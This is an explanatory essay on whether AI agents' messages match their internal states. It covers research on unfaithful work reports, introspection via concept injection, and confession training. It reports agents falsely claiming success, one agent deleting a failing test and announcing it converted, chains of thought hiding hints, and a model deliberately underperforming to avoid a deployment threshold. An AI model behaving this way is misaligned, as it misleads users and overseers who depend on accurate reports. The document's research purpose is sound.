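# The gap between what AI agents say and their internal states, and whether communication protocols can close it

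## Messages, internal states and what a receiver relies on

An AI agent is a program that takes actions and exchanges messages to complete a task. Most agents today run on a large language model. A message is anything one agent sends another, such as an English sentence or a block of structured data. Agents that share a job learn about each other mainly through messages. They can rarely inspect the sender's internal state, which is what its computation holds when it sends a message. This state includes the text the sender is working from, any stored beliefs or plans, and the numbers inside its neural network. The representational gap is the difference between what an agent's message conveys about that state, directly or by implication, and what the state is. Engineers have tried to narrow the gap with communication protocols, which are rules for which messages agents may send, what form they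 take, and what must accompany them.

Suppose an agent that handles orders sends this message to a payments agent, a program that can send money: "The tests passed, Alice approved this refund, and I am confident the order is valid." The payments agent would have to look in a different place to check each part. "The tests passed" is a claim about an event, and if the tests ran, there should be a log. "Alice approved this refund" is a claim about authority. A record of Alice's click would help, but whether she may approve refunds of this size, and whether her approval covers this order, depends on the company's rules. "I am confident" is a claim about the sender's own state, and no outside record of that exists.

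Even claims about events, the easiest of the three to check, are often wrong. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) annotated 435 reports that coding agents had written for real developers. In 162 of them (37.24%), they found at least one claim that the agent's own records contradicted or failed to support. One agent reported that its repair "ensures tables exist" in a database, but the new routine discarded every database command it was supposed to run. The user saw that the repair had failed when the same errors appeared after a server restart, but an agent that picks up the job in a fresh session may have only the report.

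### How an agent produces a message

*Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model agent as a loop. The agent takes in an observation, retrieves relevant material from its memory, reasons, plans, acts through a tool (another program it can call), and stores the result for the next round. Sending a message is another action in this loop.

The language model receives its context, a long text that can contain instructions, the task, earlier messages, tool results and retrieved memories. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes a list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. The numbers it computes in these layers are its activations. It uses the last layer's activations to score every token in its vocabulary. Software turns the scores into probabilities, picks one token, adds it to the context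 and runs the model again. The tokens picked this way form the message.

The words "I am confident" appear because they scored well after that context. No step in this procedure looks up a belief and copies it out, and the words can score well for reasons that have little to do with the order. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) point out in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* that training on human preferences rewards fluent, confident and agreeable answers but does not directly supervise the internal states.

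An experiment by Villuri and colleagues shows how much information in a model's activations can be missing from its answers. They gave a very small model (0.6 billion parameters) 1,200 logical conclusions, half of them valid and half made invalid by a single edit, and asked whether each followed from its premises. The model answered YES every time. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input and detects one property. The probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The information was still present at the last step, where the difference between the model's scores for YES and NO separated the conclusions with an AUC of 0.887. But the difference always fell on the YES side of the cut-off. Shifting the cut-off by one fitted number raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

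So a receiver could learn nothing from this sender's answers, although the sender's state held most of the information the receiver needed. This shows only that such a gap can exist. A related 8-billion-parameter model got 94.3% right when it had to choose between the two words.

### What "belief" can mean for such a system

Whether the sender believes the order is valid matters to the payments agent. "Believes" could mean at least three things here: that the sender says the order is valid when asked, that a probe reads "valid" from its activations, or that it acts as if the order is valid.

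The answer is the cheapest to get and is simply another output of the same process.

*Understanding Large Language Models*, a 2026 overview, explains how researchers usually build a probe: they record a model's activations while it processes true and false statements, then train a linear classifier to tell the two apart. In small models such as Llama-3-8B, probes work best on the middle layers. In later layers the information either disappears or stops being linearly separable, so a wrong answer does not always mean that the model failed to register the truth. The same activations also contain the answer the model is about to give. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) trains one probe to find the correct option and another to find the option the model will pick, and the second often exceeds 90% accuracy. It is unclear which of them reads the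 model's belief, because a probe finds what its trainer labelled, and extracting information from activations does not show that the model uses it. *Structured but Silent* (2026) measures a "representation-to-verbalization gap", the mismatch between a probe's predictions and the same model's stated classifications, without using the word "belief".

Of the criteria for belief, action has the longest history in philosophy. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) cites Robert Stalnaker's version, on which an agent believes a claim if it is inclined to act in ways that would get it what it wants if that claim and its other beliefs were true. On this view, an order agent that says it is confident an order is valid, then quietly holds the parcel back for inspection, either does not believe the order is valid or does not believe it very firmly.

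Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, turned the idea into a test. They gave a model a medical case and asked for the probability of a disease. In a separate context, they gave it the same case and asked for a decision. If the stated probability contained all the model's information relevant to the decision, then among cases with the same stated probability, the decision should not help predict who is ill. The models' decisions did help, so they carried information that the stated probabilities left out, though the discrepancy was small for the strongest models. An advantage of the test is that it requires no assumption about the model's preferences, which nobody has a good way of finding out. However, a model that reports random numbers and acts at random would pass, so Yamin and colleagues also check that decisions shift in a consistent direction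 as the stated probability rises.

It is still an open question whether any of this amounts to belief in the full sense. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes conditions that an internal representation would have to meet. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets that question aside and uses "belief" to mean a commitment, grounded in evidence, that an agent stores, updates and allows to influence what it does next. That definition is enough for the payments agent, whose problem is more basic. It needs to know what the sender will act on, but an ordinary message contains only what the sender answers.

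### Where the gap comes from

Insincerity is the familiar source of the gap, where the sender's message doesn't match its internal state. For example, the order agent has the failed test in its context and has represented the failure, but it writes "passed" because it plans to close the ticket. An insincere message can still be true. Li and colleagues give an example from Werewolf, a party game in which the villagers try to vote out hidden wolves. One wolf correctly accuses another, and the other players conclude that the accuser must be on their side, as the accuser intended.

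A failure of self-knowledge involves no such plan. The sender reports on its own state, but that state does not cause the report. It may write "I am confident" only because it learned in training to end reports of this type that way, with no connection to anything in its activations that tracks how likely the order is to be valid. The statement might still be right by luck.

The sender and receiver may also understand a message differently, because they use one word for two things or because the message leaves out content that was in the sender's internal state. "Valid" might mean to the order agent that the order number exists, and to the payments agent that the return period has not run out. *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses the request "Book a flight to Springfield", which a human travel agent would answer by asking whether the customer meant Illinois or Massachusetts.

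Honest error is a separate category, in which the message matches the sender's state but the state is wrong about the world. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten coding agents chains of 20 requests, each building on the code left by the previous one. After every request, they ran tests that the agents could not see. The agents tended to submit work once their own tests passed, even when those tests had missed a mistake. A request that started from broken code failed about twice as often as one that started from sound code.

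An agent's report that its own tests passed can be true and still be almost no evidence that the code is correct. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents extend software in stages, only 52.7% of the stages that ended with the agent's own tests passing also passed the hidden tests. Among runs at the same stage of the same task, the hidden tests passed 52.9% of the time when the agent's final test had passed and 47.9% of the time when it had failed, a difference of only five percentage points. A second agent's opinion doesn't help much either. When Cuadron and Gupta asked models whether a finished piece of code was correct, the models were right 53% of the time.

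Even a perfect comparison of an agent's message with its internal state would not detect an honest error, because the message matches the state. Checking the message against the world can show that a claim is false, but not why the sender made it. Yang and colleagues compared reports with work records rather than activations, so their 37% combines honest errors with any insincere reports, in unknown proportions.

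### How far a message should move the receiver

Psychologists use the term epistemic vigilance for the habit of monitoring how reliable other people are and what they want. According to *Under the Influence* (2026), recent research finds that a Bayesian model best captures how people do this, and Bayes' rule also shows what an agent would need to know before relying on a message. For the claim about the tests it reads:

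P(pass, given the message) = P(message after a pass) × P(pass) ÷ [P(message after a pass) × P(pass) + P(message after a failure) × P(failure)]

Suppose the payments agent starts out 90% sure that the tests passed, and the sender reports "passed" 99% of the time after a pass and 50% of the time after a failure. The top of the fraction is 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891, and the bottom is 0.891 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.941. The message therefore raises the payments agent's confidence from 90% to about 94.7%. If the sender always reports "passed", the fraction becomes 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1), and the payments agent's confidence stays at 90%.

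The message multiplies the odds by the ratio between the two reporting rates. In the first case the ratio is about 2, so the odds rise from 9 to 1 to roughly 18 to 1. In the second it is 1, so the odds stay at 9 to 1. The receiver learns little about this ratio from a long run of correct "passed" messages, because it also has to know what the sender reports after a failure, and failures may be rare.

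Both senders have real counterparts. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, compared agents' closing messages with the database in thousands of simulated customer-service conversations. In airline tasks, 45% of failures ended with the agent claiming success, and in retail tasks about 48% did. One airline agent told the customer that it had processed a $686 refund, but the database had no record of it. With either rate in the formula and the other numbers unchanged, the receiver ends up at about 95%. In telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the outcome independently, the rate was 3%, which would take the receiver to 99.7%. Advani does not attribute the lower rate to the independent check alone, since only one domain had such a check and it also differed from the others in other ways.

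In AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks such as payments and shopping, two of the four agent designs wrote "success" into a status field whenever they finished, regardless of the outcome. Advani excluded both from the analysis because the field carried no information.

Receivers that run on language models may not reason this way. Advani asked five models to judge from the transcripts whether the agents had succeeded, and none scored above an AUC of 0.65 at telling false successes from real ones. Confident closing language swayed them whether or not the agent had succeeded.

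The receiver is worse off with "I am confident" than with "passed". Someone can use the logs to count how often "passed" was true, and how often orders turned out to be valid when the sender said it was confident. But the second count only compares the message with the outcome. It doesn't show whether the sender's internal state affected its choice of words, so the receiver can't tell whether the pattern will persist when the sender's instructions or incentives change.

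### What A2A and MCP standardise

Two protocols dominate current practice, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and Agent2Agent (A2A). Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024 to connect AI applications with external systems (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*), and its latest version dates from July 2026. Google released A2A in April 2025, and version 1.0 followed in March 2026. According to *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), MCP covers how an agent uses a tool, and A2A covers how one agent delegates work to another.

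A2A standardises four objects. An agent card is a file in which an agent's provider describes its skills and how to reach it. A task is a unit of work with an identifier and a status, a message carries text or data, and an artifact is what the task produced. The protocol treats agents as opaque to one another. An early version of Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lists among its goals letting agents work together "without needing access to each other's internal state". This lets companies connect agents they built separately, and it also makes the representational gap part of the design.

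A task's status can be "completed" or "failed". In the sample code that Ghumare prints, the working agent's own routine sends the "completed" status, along with the text "Done!". The server raises an error if an agent sends its updates in the wrong order, but not if the agent never did the work. A receiver that relies on the status field is therefore relying on the agent's own report, as with AppWorld's "success".

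Yuan and colleagues compared 18 agent protocols, including MCP and A2A, and found that most handle delivery and message format well. Far fewer explicitly support what the survey calls the semantic layer, which covers asking for clarification, keeping a shared context, and verification. MCP has little or no explicit support for these. A2A supports clarification and shared context but only partly supports verification. They graded the protocols by reading the specifications, not by testing running systems, but the grades fit the refund case well enough. Over A2A, the payments agent can authenticate the sender and can address a difference of meaning by asking what "valid" means, but neither standard gives it a way to tell whether the answer is true.

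MCP can help indirectly by letting the payments agent query the test log or the order database itself. The agent then relies on whoever runs the log or database instead of on the sender, unless the message includes evidence the agent can check on its own. The agent can't check the sender's confidence this way, because no database records it.

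## Whether language models can report their own internal states

If the order agent writes "I am confident", the payments agent can reply over A2A and ask what its confidence is based on. The answer is useful only if it depends on the internal state it describes. A self-report that is accurate because of this dependence counts as introspection, and researchers disagree about whether language models can introspect.

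Conversation alone can't show whether a language model can report its internal states. Models learn from text in which people describe their own thoughts, so a model can give a fluent account of its reasoning whether or not anything in its activations matches. Checking the account requires knowing the internal state, which researchers normally don't. Since 2025, they have got round this by creating the state themselves. They alter a known part of the model's activations without changing the text it reads, then ask the model what changed. They also ask the same question in control runs, where they have altered nothing, to measure how often the model reports a change anyway.

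### Concept injection

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used a method called concept injection to test Claude models made by Anthropic, where he works. He gave a model a prompt such as "Tell me about bread", recorded its activations just before it replied, and subtracted its average activations for the same prompt with other words in place of "bread". The resulting list of numbers represented what was particular to bread. He then told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its network, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. While the model read the question and answered, he added the bread numbers to its activations at one layer.

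A reply counted as a success if it was coherent, said yes, named the right concept, and claimed to notice the injection before mentioning that concept. The last condition matters because a model injected with the concept of bread will eventually write about bread, and could then infer the injection from its own text. Claude Opus 4.1, which did best along with Opus 4, succeeded on about 20% of trials at the most favourable layer and injection strength. In 100 control trials without an injection, none of the standard Claude models claimed to detect one.

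In one failed trial, Lindsey injected "ocean", and the model denied any injected thought and then remarked that the ocean was calm. When he turned the strength up, models stopped commenting on the concept, which instead dominated their replies. One that had received "dust" described a faint speck of dust as if it could see it. The 20% figure depends on the explanation at the start. When he asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies pointed to the injected concept.

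Lindsey sets four criteria for introspection. The report must be accurate. It must be grounded, so that a different state would have produced a different report. (A model that calls itself a language model is accurate, but it is repeating a phrase learned in training rather than examining its state.) The state must influence the report internally, which excludes a model that infers its state from what it has already written. Finally, the model must register something about the state before reporting it, which he calls metacognitive representation. If someone stimulates a model so that it tends to say "love" and then asks what it is thinking about, it can answer "I am thinking about love" without self-knowledge, because "love" is the likeliest word to complete the sentence. Asking whether there is an injected thought is harder to answer correctly without self-knowledge, because a tendency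 to say "love" doesn't make "yes" a natural answer. Lindsey treats success on that question as only indirect evidence for the fourth criterion.

Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to what a receiver might want to ask, which is whether the sender meant what it said. Lindsey put an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's reply and asked whether it had meant to say that. The model called it an accident. When he also injected the numbers representing "bread" into the model's activations from before that word, the model accepted the word as its own and said it was intentional. Its answer therefore depended on its earlier activations as well as on the text, but the intention it claimed was one that Lindsey had planted.

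### Scoring answers against sham runs

A detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate, for the same reason that "passed" means little from an agent that always reports it. Researchers often combine the two in a measure called d′ (d-prime):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of altered runs on which the model reports a change, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sham runs on which it does. The function z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A model with equal rates scores zero, however often it reports a change.

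Suppose a model answers "yes" on 60% of altered runs and 55% of sham runs. Its d′ is the difference between z(0.60), about 0.253, and z(0.55), about 0.126, which is about 0.13. The same answers give an AUROC of 0.525, which is the probability that a randomly chosen altered run scores higher than a randomly chosen sham run, with ties counting half. If half of all runs are altered, a "yes" should raise the receiver's probability that the run was altered from 50% to about 52%.

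Lindsey's results are very different, with a 20% hit rate and no false alarms in 100 controls. Zero false alarms would make d′ infinite, but counting half a false alarm gives a d′ of about 1.7. The AUROC is still only 0.60, because the model missed most injections. A "yes" is therefore close to conclusive, but a "no" only lowers the probability of an injection from 50% to about 44%, so the absence of a complaint is very weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

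Injection can also make a model more likely to answer yes to any question, which a sham run can't detect because it involves no injection. Lindsey therefore injected the same concepts while asking unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, and found no increase in yes answers. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) does report such an increase in its experiments, which is one reason later studies ask the model to say where a change occurred.

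### Ferrara's eight models

In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) tested eight open-weight models from seven families, with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. While a model processed an ordinary benchmark question, Ferrara zeroed, scaled, added noise to or replaced its activations, usually at layer 16, and then asked the model whether its computation had changed. These alterations contained no concept for the model to name.

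Sham runs were one of three comparisons. Ferrara also applied random changes, to test whether a model detected the particular alteration or just general damage. This comparison is fair only if the random change disturbs the model's output as much as the targeted one does, and Ferrara achieved that match in only one model. The third comparison used a separate, unaltered copy of the model that was given only the visible text, to estimate how much an outsider could have guessed.

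Over more than 78,000 measurements, no model's answers distinguished altered runs from sham runs by more than a negligible margin. The main result, an AUROC of about 0.5007 from 11,216 pairs of runs on two of the models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, rules out an advantage of more than 0.15 percentage points. The test of all eight models used only 508 pairs and gave a d′ of 0.0000 (95% interval −0.041 to 0.043). Ferrara also altered other kinds of component and other layers in three models, and these 19,520 further measurements did not change the conclusion.

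The two main models failed in opposite ways. Qwen answered that nothing had changed on essentially every run. In the eight-model test, Mistral reported a change on 94.9% of altered runs and 89.5% of sham runs. This gave a d′ of 0.37 over 74 pairs, which looks like a weak ability. In the larger test, with 3,646 pairs, Mistral's d′ was only 0.022.

The activations did contain the information. Linear probes distinguished altered runs from sham runs with 95.8% accuracy in Qwen and 75.0% in Mistral, where guessing would give 50%. Probes on layers closer to the output made no errors on the 48 held-out examples. Ferrara concludes that the failure occurs between the internal state and the words. The comparison slightly favors the probes, which learned from 144 labelled examples while the models got none. But the test can detect the ability when a model has it, since a version of Qwen that Ferrara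 had trained to report such alterations got all 200 test runs right.

Qwen's stated confidence carried some of the signal, though a receiver might not check it. Qwen gave the same yes-or-no answer every time, so the answer's AUROC was exactly 0.500. But Ferrara also asked how sure it was, and its stated confidence separated altered runs from shams with an AUROC of 0.647, averaging 0.62 after an alteration and 0.86 after a sham. One other model showed a weaker effect of this kind, and the remaining six showed none. Ferrara singled out the two largest of eight estimates without correcting for that selection, so only the result for Qwen looks solid.

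The exact value of the near-zero d′ is also uncertain. Models often gave answers that the software couldn't parse, especially after an alteration. Ferrara dropped those runs, but counting them as no evidence of detection moves the pooled d′ from 0.0039 to −0.122, a change much larger than the effect being measured. Neither figure suggests that the models can report these alterations.

### What noticing would prove

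Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that passing such a test would not establish that a model introspects in the strong sense, for which they set two conditions.

One condition that Singh and colleagues set is privileged access, meaning that the report must depend on something in the model's internal state that nobody could work out from its input. In an earlier study, researchers measured which of two conflicting "beliefs" was stronger inside a model: the fact it had learned in training (the capital of France is Paris) or a false claim in its prompt (the capital is Rome). They sorted the measurements into three groups and asked the model to predict the group from examples. It was right 42% to 54% of the time, depending on the model and the belief, and the researchers took this as a sign of introspection. Singh and colleagues then trained simple classifiers on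 only a pair of names from each question, such as "France" and "Rome", as represented before the model processes them. The classifiers scored 48% to 57% without seeing the model's state or even the false claim, so the model's success doesn't show that it consulted its state.

Concept injection meets this condition, because the text is the same with and without the injection. The other condition, second-order computation, is stricter and requires the report to come from a representation about another representation, something like "my normal state has been tampered with". Singh and colleagues give the example of a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. Such a rule could be reliable, and its output would depend on the internal state, but we wouldn't say that it monitors itself.

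In Lindsey's design, a model's state is unusual on exactly the trials where someone has altered its activations, so correct detections don't show which of the two the model is responding to. Singh and colleagues separated them by adding a condition that manipulated only the prompt. They told the model that it was obsessed with some concept and that everything it wanted to say related to it, but left its activations alone. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's pattern of few false alarms and a fair number of detections, often reported this prompt as an injected thought. When the researchers offered a third answer for manipulation through the prompt, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may be detecting irregularity of any kind and that the existing tests can't show introspection,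 though they don't claim that the models lack it.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026) reached a related conclusion from models' wrong guesses in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*. They injected 821 concepts into two much larger models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At its best layer, Qwen claimed to detect an injection on 53.9% of coherent trials, and neither model raised a false alarm. But Qwen named the concept correctly on at most 13.9% of trials at any layer, and 74.8% of its wrong guesses were "apple", whatever the injected concept was. If Qwen had partial access to the content, we would expect its wrong guesses to be at least related to the right answer. Lederman and Mahowald compare this to an old account of human introspection, in which people notice that something is off and then make up an explanation.

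Even the detections call for some caution. At one setting, the same Qwen model said on 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and agreed on 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were lower than the rate at which it reported injections in itself at the same layer, so a general willingness to say yes explains only part of the result there. At many other layers, the model was as likely to say that a different model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself.

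### The components that regulate a report

Lederman and Mahowald also looked at the trials on which the models answered "no". In the middle layers, the odds of "yes" against "no" were often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection. The difference disappeared near the output, which suggests that later layers suppressed the "yes".

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), including Lindsey, traced a mechanism that Gemma3-27B uses to detect injected concepts. Certain components in its later layers, called gates, push the model towards answering "no" by default. An injected concept activates many components in earlier layers, called "evidence carriers", each of which responds to particular kinds of disturbance. Together they suppress the gates, which allows the model to answer "yes". When the researchers reset the gates to their values without an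 injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%, even though the injected concept was still present.

The gates appear to come from training. The base version of the model, before it had learned to act as an assistant, claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. In OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers published its intermediate versions, the ability to detect injections was absent after the model learned to imitate good answers and appeared when it later learned from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Training can also suppress reports. When Macar and colleagues removed the refusal-producing direction from Gemma's activations, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. They suspect that the model had learned to deny having thoughts, in which case some of its "no" answers reflect what an assistant is supposed to say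 about itself.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) found a comparable division in three smaller models, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*. They injected a concept at one of ten marked words, or nowhere, and had the model answer with a position or "none". They scored only the first token of the answer, so the model could not have inferred the position from text it had already written. On average the models named the right position 44% to 66% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. About 32 attention heads (components that carry information between tokens) controlled whether the model named any position at all, and one or two heads in a later layer controlled which position it named. When Zou and colleagues fed the two groups signals from injections at different positions, the model named the position fed to the later heads in 38% to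 40% of trials and the position fed to the other group in 3% to 5%.

In these results, particular components carry the signal, and switching them changes the report in the expected way. This is evidence against the suspicion that a successful report is just a lucky side effect of the injection. It is less clear whether the results satisfy Singh and colleagues' second condition, because a gate that opens for many kinds of disturbance might be a more elaborate version of the rule that checks the size of the activations. Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an internal change is introspection if the report meets Lindsey's criteria, so they don't accept anomaly detection as a rival explanation.

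### Why the studies disagree

Much of the dispute between Singh and colleagues and Zou and colleagues is over definitions. Both could accept that some models respond to a disturbance inside them, and that the response often reveals little about its cause. They disagree about whether this counts as introspection. The question is unsettled for humans too. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) notes that some scholars tie introspection closely to consciousness, while others consider it an illusion.

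Models do better under a looser definition of introspection. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, count a model as introspective if it can predict its own behaviour without working through the task first. For example, they asked models what the fifth word of their answer would be, or which side they would take in an ethical dilemma after thinking it over. Models generally predicted their own behaviour better than other models predicted it. This ability may be more useful to a receiver that needs to predict the sender's next action, but it isn't evidence that the sender can describe its current state.

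Neither definitions nor model size explains why Ferrara found no evidence that models can report their internal states while Zou and colleagues found some. Both tested the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. The model answered at chance in Ferrara's test, though over only 56 pairs, and located injections 44% of the time in Zou and colleagues' test. The two most capable models Lindsey tested did best, but among the rest he found no close relation between general capability and success.

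The type of alteration is a better candidate explanation. Zou and colleagues injected concepts and tested each model only on the 300 it had located most accurately in a preliminary round. When they replaced the concepts with random directions of the same size, accuracy dropped below chance. Lindsey's random directions were also rarely detected, in only 9 of 100 trials at a much greater strength. Ferrara's alterations had no meaning that a model could recognise, so they may be similarly hard to detect.

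Results also depend on the format of the question and answer. Ferrara required answers in a fixed data format, and Macar and colleagues found that a rigid format suppressed detection in Gemma3-27B, though not in the much larger Qwen3-235B. The order and type of labels affected Zou and colleagues' results. When the labels were shuffled digits, Llama correctly answered "none" on only 13% of the runs without an injection.

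A single experimental setting can greatly affect how well a model detects changes to its activations. The clearest example is an experiment in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026), in which OLMo 3 32B read nine sentences and had to name the one whose activations had been altered. When the alteration was at the first layer and four times the typical size of the activations there, the model was right 89.6% of the time. With the same relative strength at layer 6, it was right 37.7% of the time. Half of the alterations were random directions, so a model can sometimes detect a meaningless change if it is large and early enough.

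Rubin and colleagues also followed the model through its training. Early on, a probe identified the altered sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's answers were at chance (11.1%). By release, the model's answers were nearly as accurate as the probe's. Even in an untrained network with random weights, the probe was right 37.2% of the time. A strong alteration therefore leaves a trace that is easy to find, and a model that learns to report it may be doing something quite shallow.

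None of these studies combined Ferrara's alterations to a model with Zou and colleagues' question, so we don't know how much of the disagreement comes from the alterations and how much from the question. Lindsey's experiments also predate the current Claude models, and the other studies don't show how those models would perform.

### What a sincere sender may be unable to say

Even if the order agent has no reason to mislead anyone and has instructions to be honest about its doubts, it may still write "I am confident" while its activations encode that the order looks wrong, just as Qwen kept answering that nothing had changed. A protocol that punishes lying or makes the sender promise to tell the truth would not correct this failure of self-knowledge, because the sender isn't withholding anything it could have reported.

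A message reporting trouble deserves more weight than one reporting none, because in the better concept-injection results false alarms were rare or absent and misses were common. The payments agent should therefore investigate "something seems off about this order" but infer little from "everything seems normal". It should be more careful with any explanation that follows, because the order agent may have registered an irregularity and then supplied a plausible reason for it, as Qwen supplied "apple". Singh and colleagues' results suggest that the source of the trouble may also be unclear, since it could be a fault in the agent's computation or just an odd message from the customer.

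Asking a model for a number instead of a yes or no might recover some of the information missing from its words. In Ferrara's test, though, Qwen's average confidence of 0.62 was informative only when compared with its usual 0.86. A receiver that sees 0.62 in a single message can't tell whether that is low for the sender. It would need a record of what the same model reports, when asked in the same way, if nothing is wrong.

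All this evidence comes from states that researchers planted in the models' activations. An agent's doubt about an order arises in the ordinary course of its work, and a model might report such doubts better or worse than it reports planted states. Hahami and colleagues warn that safety measures built on unreliable self-reports could give false assurance while real problems go unnoticed. The payments agent would be falsely assured if the order agent answered every question about its own state fluently and in good faith, but would have given the same answers had its state been different.

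## Training models to report accurately on themselves

In Ferrara's experiments, probes found information in the activations that the models' answers left out. A model might therefore be able to learn to connect its internal states to the words that describe them. Some developers try to train models to do this directly. Others have the simpler aim of getting a model to admit what it did and why.

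### How accurate reports are without such training

In April 2025, Anthropic published a test of whether models disclose the reasons for their answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1, two reasoning models that write out a chain of thought before they answer, answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as "a Stanford Professor indicates the answer is [A]". If a model switched to the hinted answer when the hint was added, the hint had very probably caused the switch, and an accurate account of the reasoning would mention it. Claude's chain of thought mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and R1's 39%. When the prompt said that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer, Claude's mentioned this 41% of the time and R1's 19%.

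The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Anthropic also trained models in settings where following a wrong hint earned a reward. The models learned to follow the hints in over 99% of cases, but in most settings their chains of thought disclosed this less than 2% of the time, and often contained a made-up argument for the wrong answer instead.

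In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran the hint test on 12 open-weight reasoning models and found higher rates, from 39.7% to 89.9%. Some of the difference may come from the scoring, because three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A keyword search found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but in only 28.6% of the final answers. For agents, this gap matters more than the overall rates, because another agent usually receives only the final answer. Young concludes that the models suppress the acknowledgement, but some of the loss may be ordinary summarising, since an answer is shorter than the reasoning behind it.

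*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), from the research organisation Transluce, examined how often coding agents oversell their work in real use, presenting it as more complete or better verified than the transcript supports. A language model judged 8,600 coding sessions. Severe cases, which were either blatant and persistent or had serious consequences, occurred in 1.8% of the sessions from a public dataset and 0.1% of those from Transluce's own work. One agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert, noted the deletion in its reasoning, and then announced "Integration Tests Converted". Yang and colleagues found a much higher rate, 37%, but they counted any report with at least one unsupported claim.

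### Confessions

The agent that deleted the test had the relevant fact in its context, so it could have reported it honestly. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to train models to give such reports. After the model answers, a system message asks it for a second output, called the confession. In it, the model lists the explicit and implicit instructions that the answer should have followed, states whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or judgement calls. Training rewards the main answer for the usual qualities, such as correctness, helpfulness and style. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score never affects the reward for the main answer.

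Suppose a model earns one point for an answer that cheats and another for a confession that the judge accepts. If the model lost the first point by admitting that it cheated, an honest confession would leave it with at most one point. A denial would keep the first point and might earn the second, so training would favour denial. If the two rewards are separate, the model keeps the first point whatever it confesses. Training then favours honesty as long as the judge is more likely to accept a true admission than a false denial.

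Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that this condition will usually hold, even if the model can fool the judge. They imagine a programming task so hard that an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the grader. Training on the main task will then favour the trick. The judge of the confession may be just as easy to fool, in which case denying the trick also succeeds half the time. But a model that confesses can show exactly how it cheated, and checking one specific admission is much easier than searching an answer for every possible fault. If the judge accepts such an admission more than half the time, confessing earns more reward than denying.

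OpenAI tested this by using the same weak model to judge both the main answers and the confessions. The task was to write text with a set number of words in each sentence, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to put "(12)" after a sentence that didn't have 12 words, and the judge became worse at spotting violations in the main answers. Over the same period, the confessions improved until the model admitted nearly all its violations.

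Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. As OpenAI words it, this is a share of all answers, not of violations. If the model broke its instructions in half its answers, it left about 9% of its violations unconfessed, and if it did so in a tenth of them, it left 44% unconfessed. A receiver needs to know the share of violations that go unconfessed to decide how much to trust a confession that reports none.

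Almost all the misses came from genuine confusion, where the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. This eases the worry about insincerity, but honest errors remain. Suppose the order agent's own tests pass but miss a fault, as often happened in Cuadron and Gupta's experiments. The agent has nothing to confess, so a confession that reports no problems adds little to its original "The tests passed".

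Confessions also reveal what a model did better than why it did it. In one test, the model learned that it wouldn't be deployed if it scored above 50%. After confession training, it often admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't say that it had done so to stay below the threshold. Barak and colleagues regard most of these cases as borderline. They also gave confessions to a monitor that had to detect whether something like a hint had influenced an answer, and in many cases this worked less well than giving it the chain of thought. A model may answer the questions in the confession form honestly and still leave out something the form didn't ask about.

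*Split Personality Training* (2026) also separates honesty from the main task, by putting the honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of additional weights that is switched off while the main model works. Training the reporter therefore can't change how the main model behaves.

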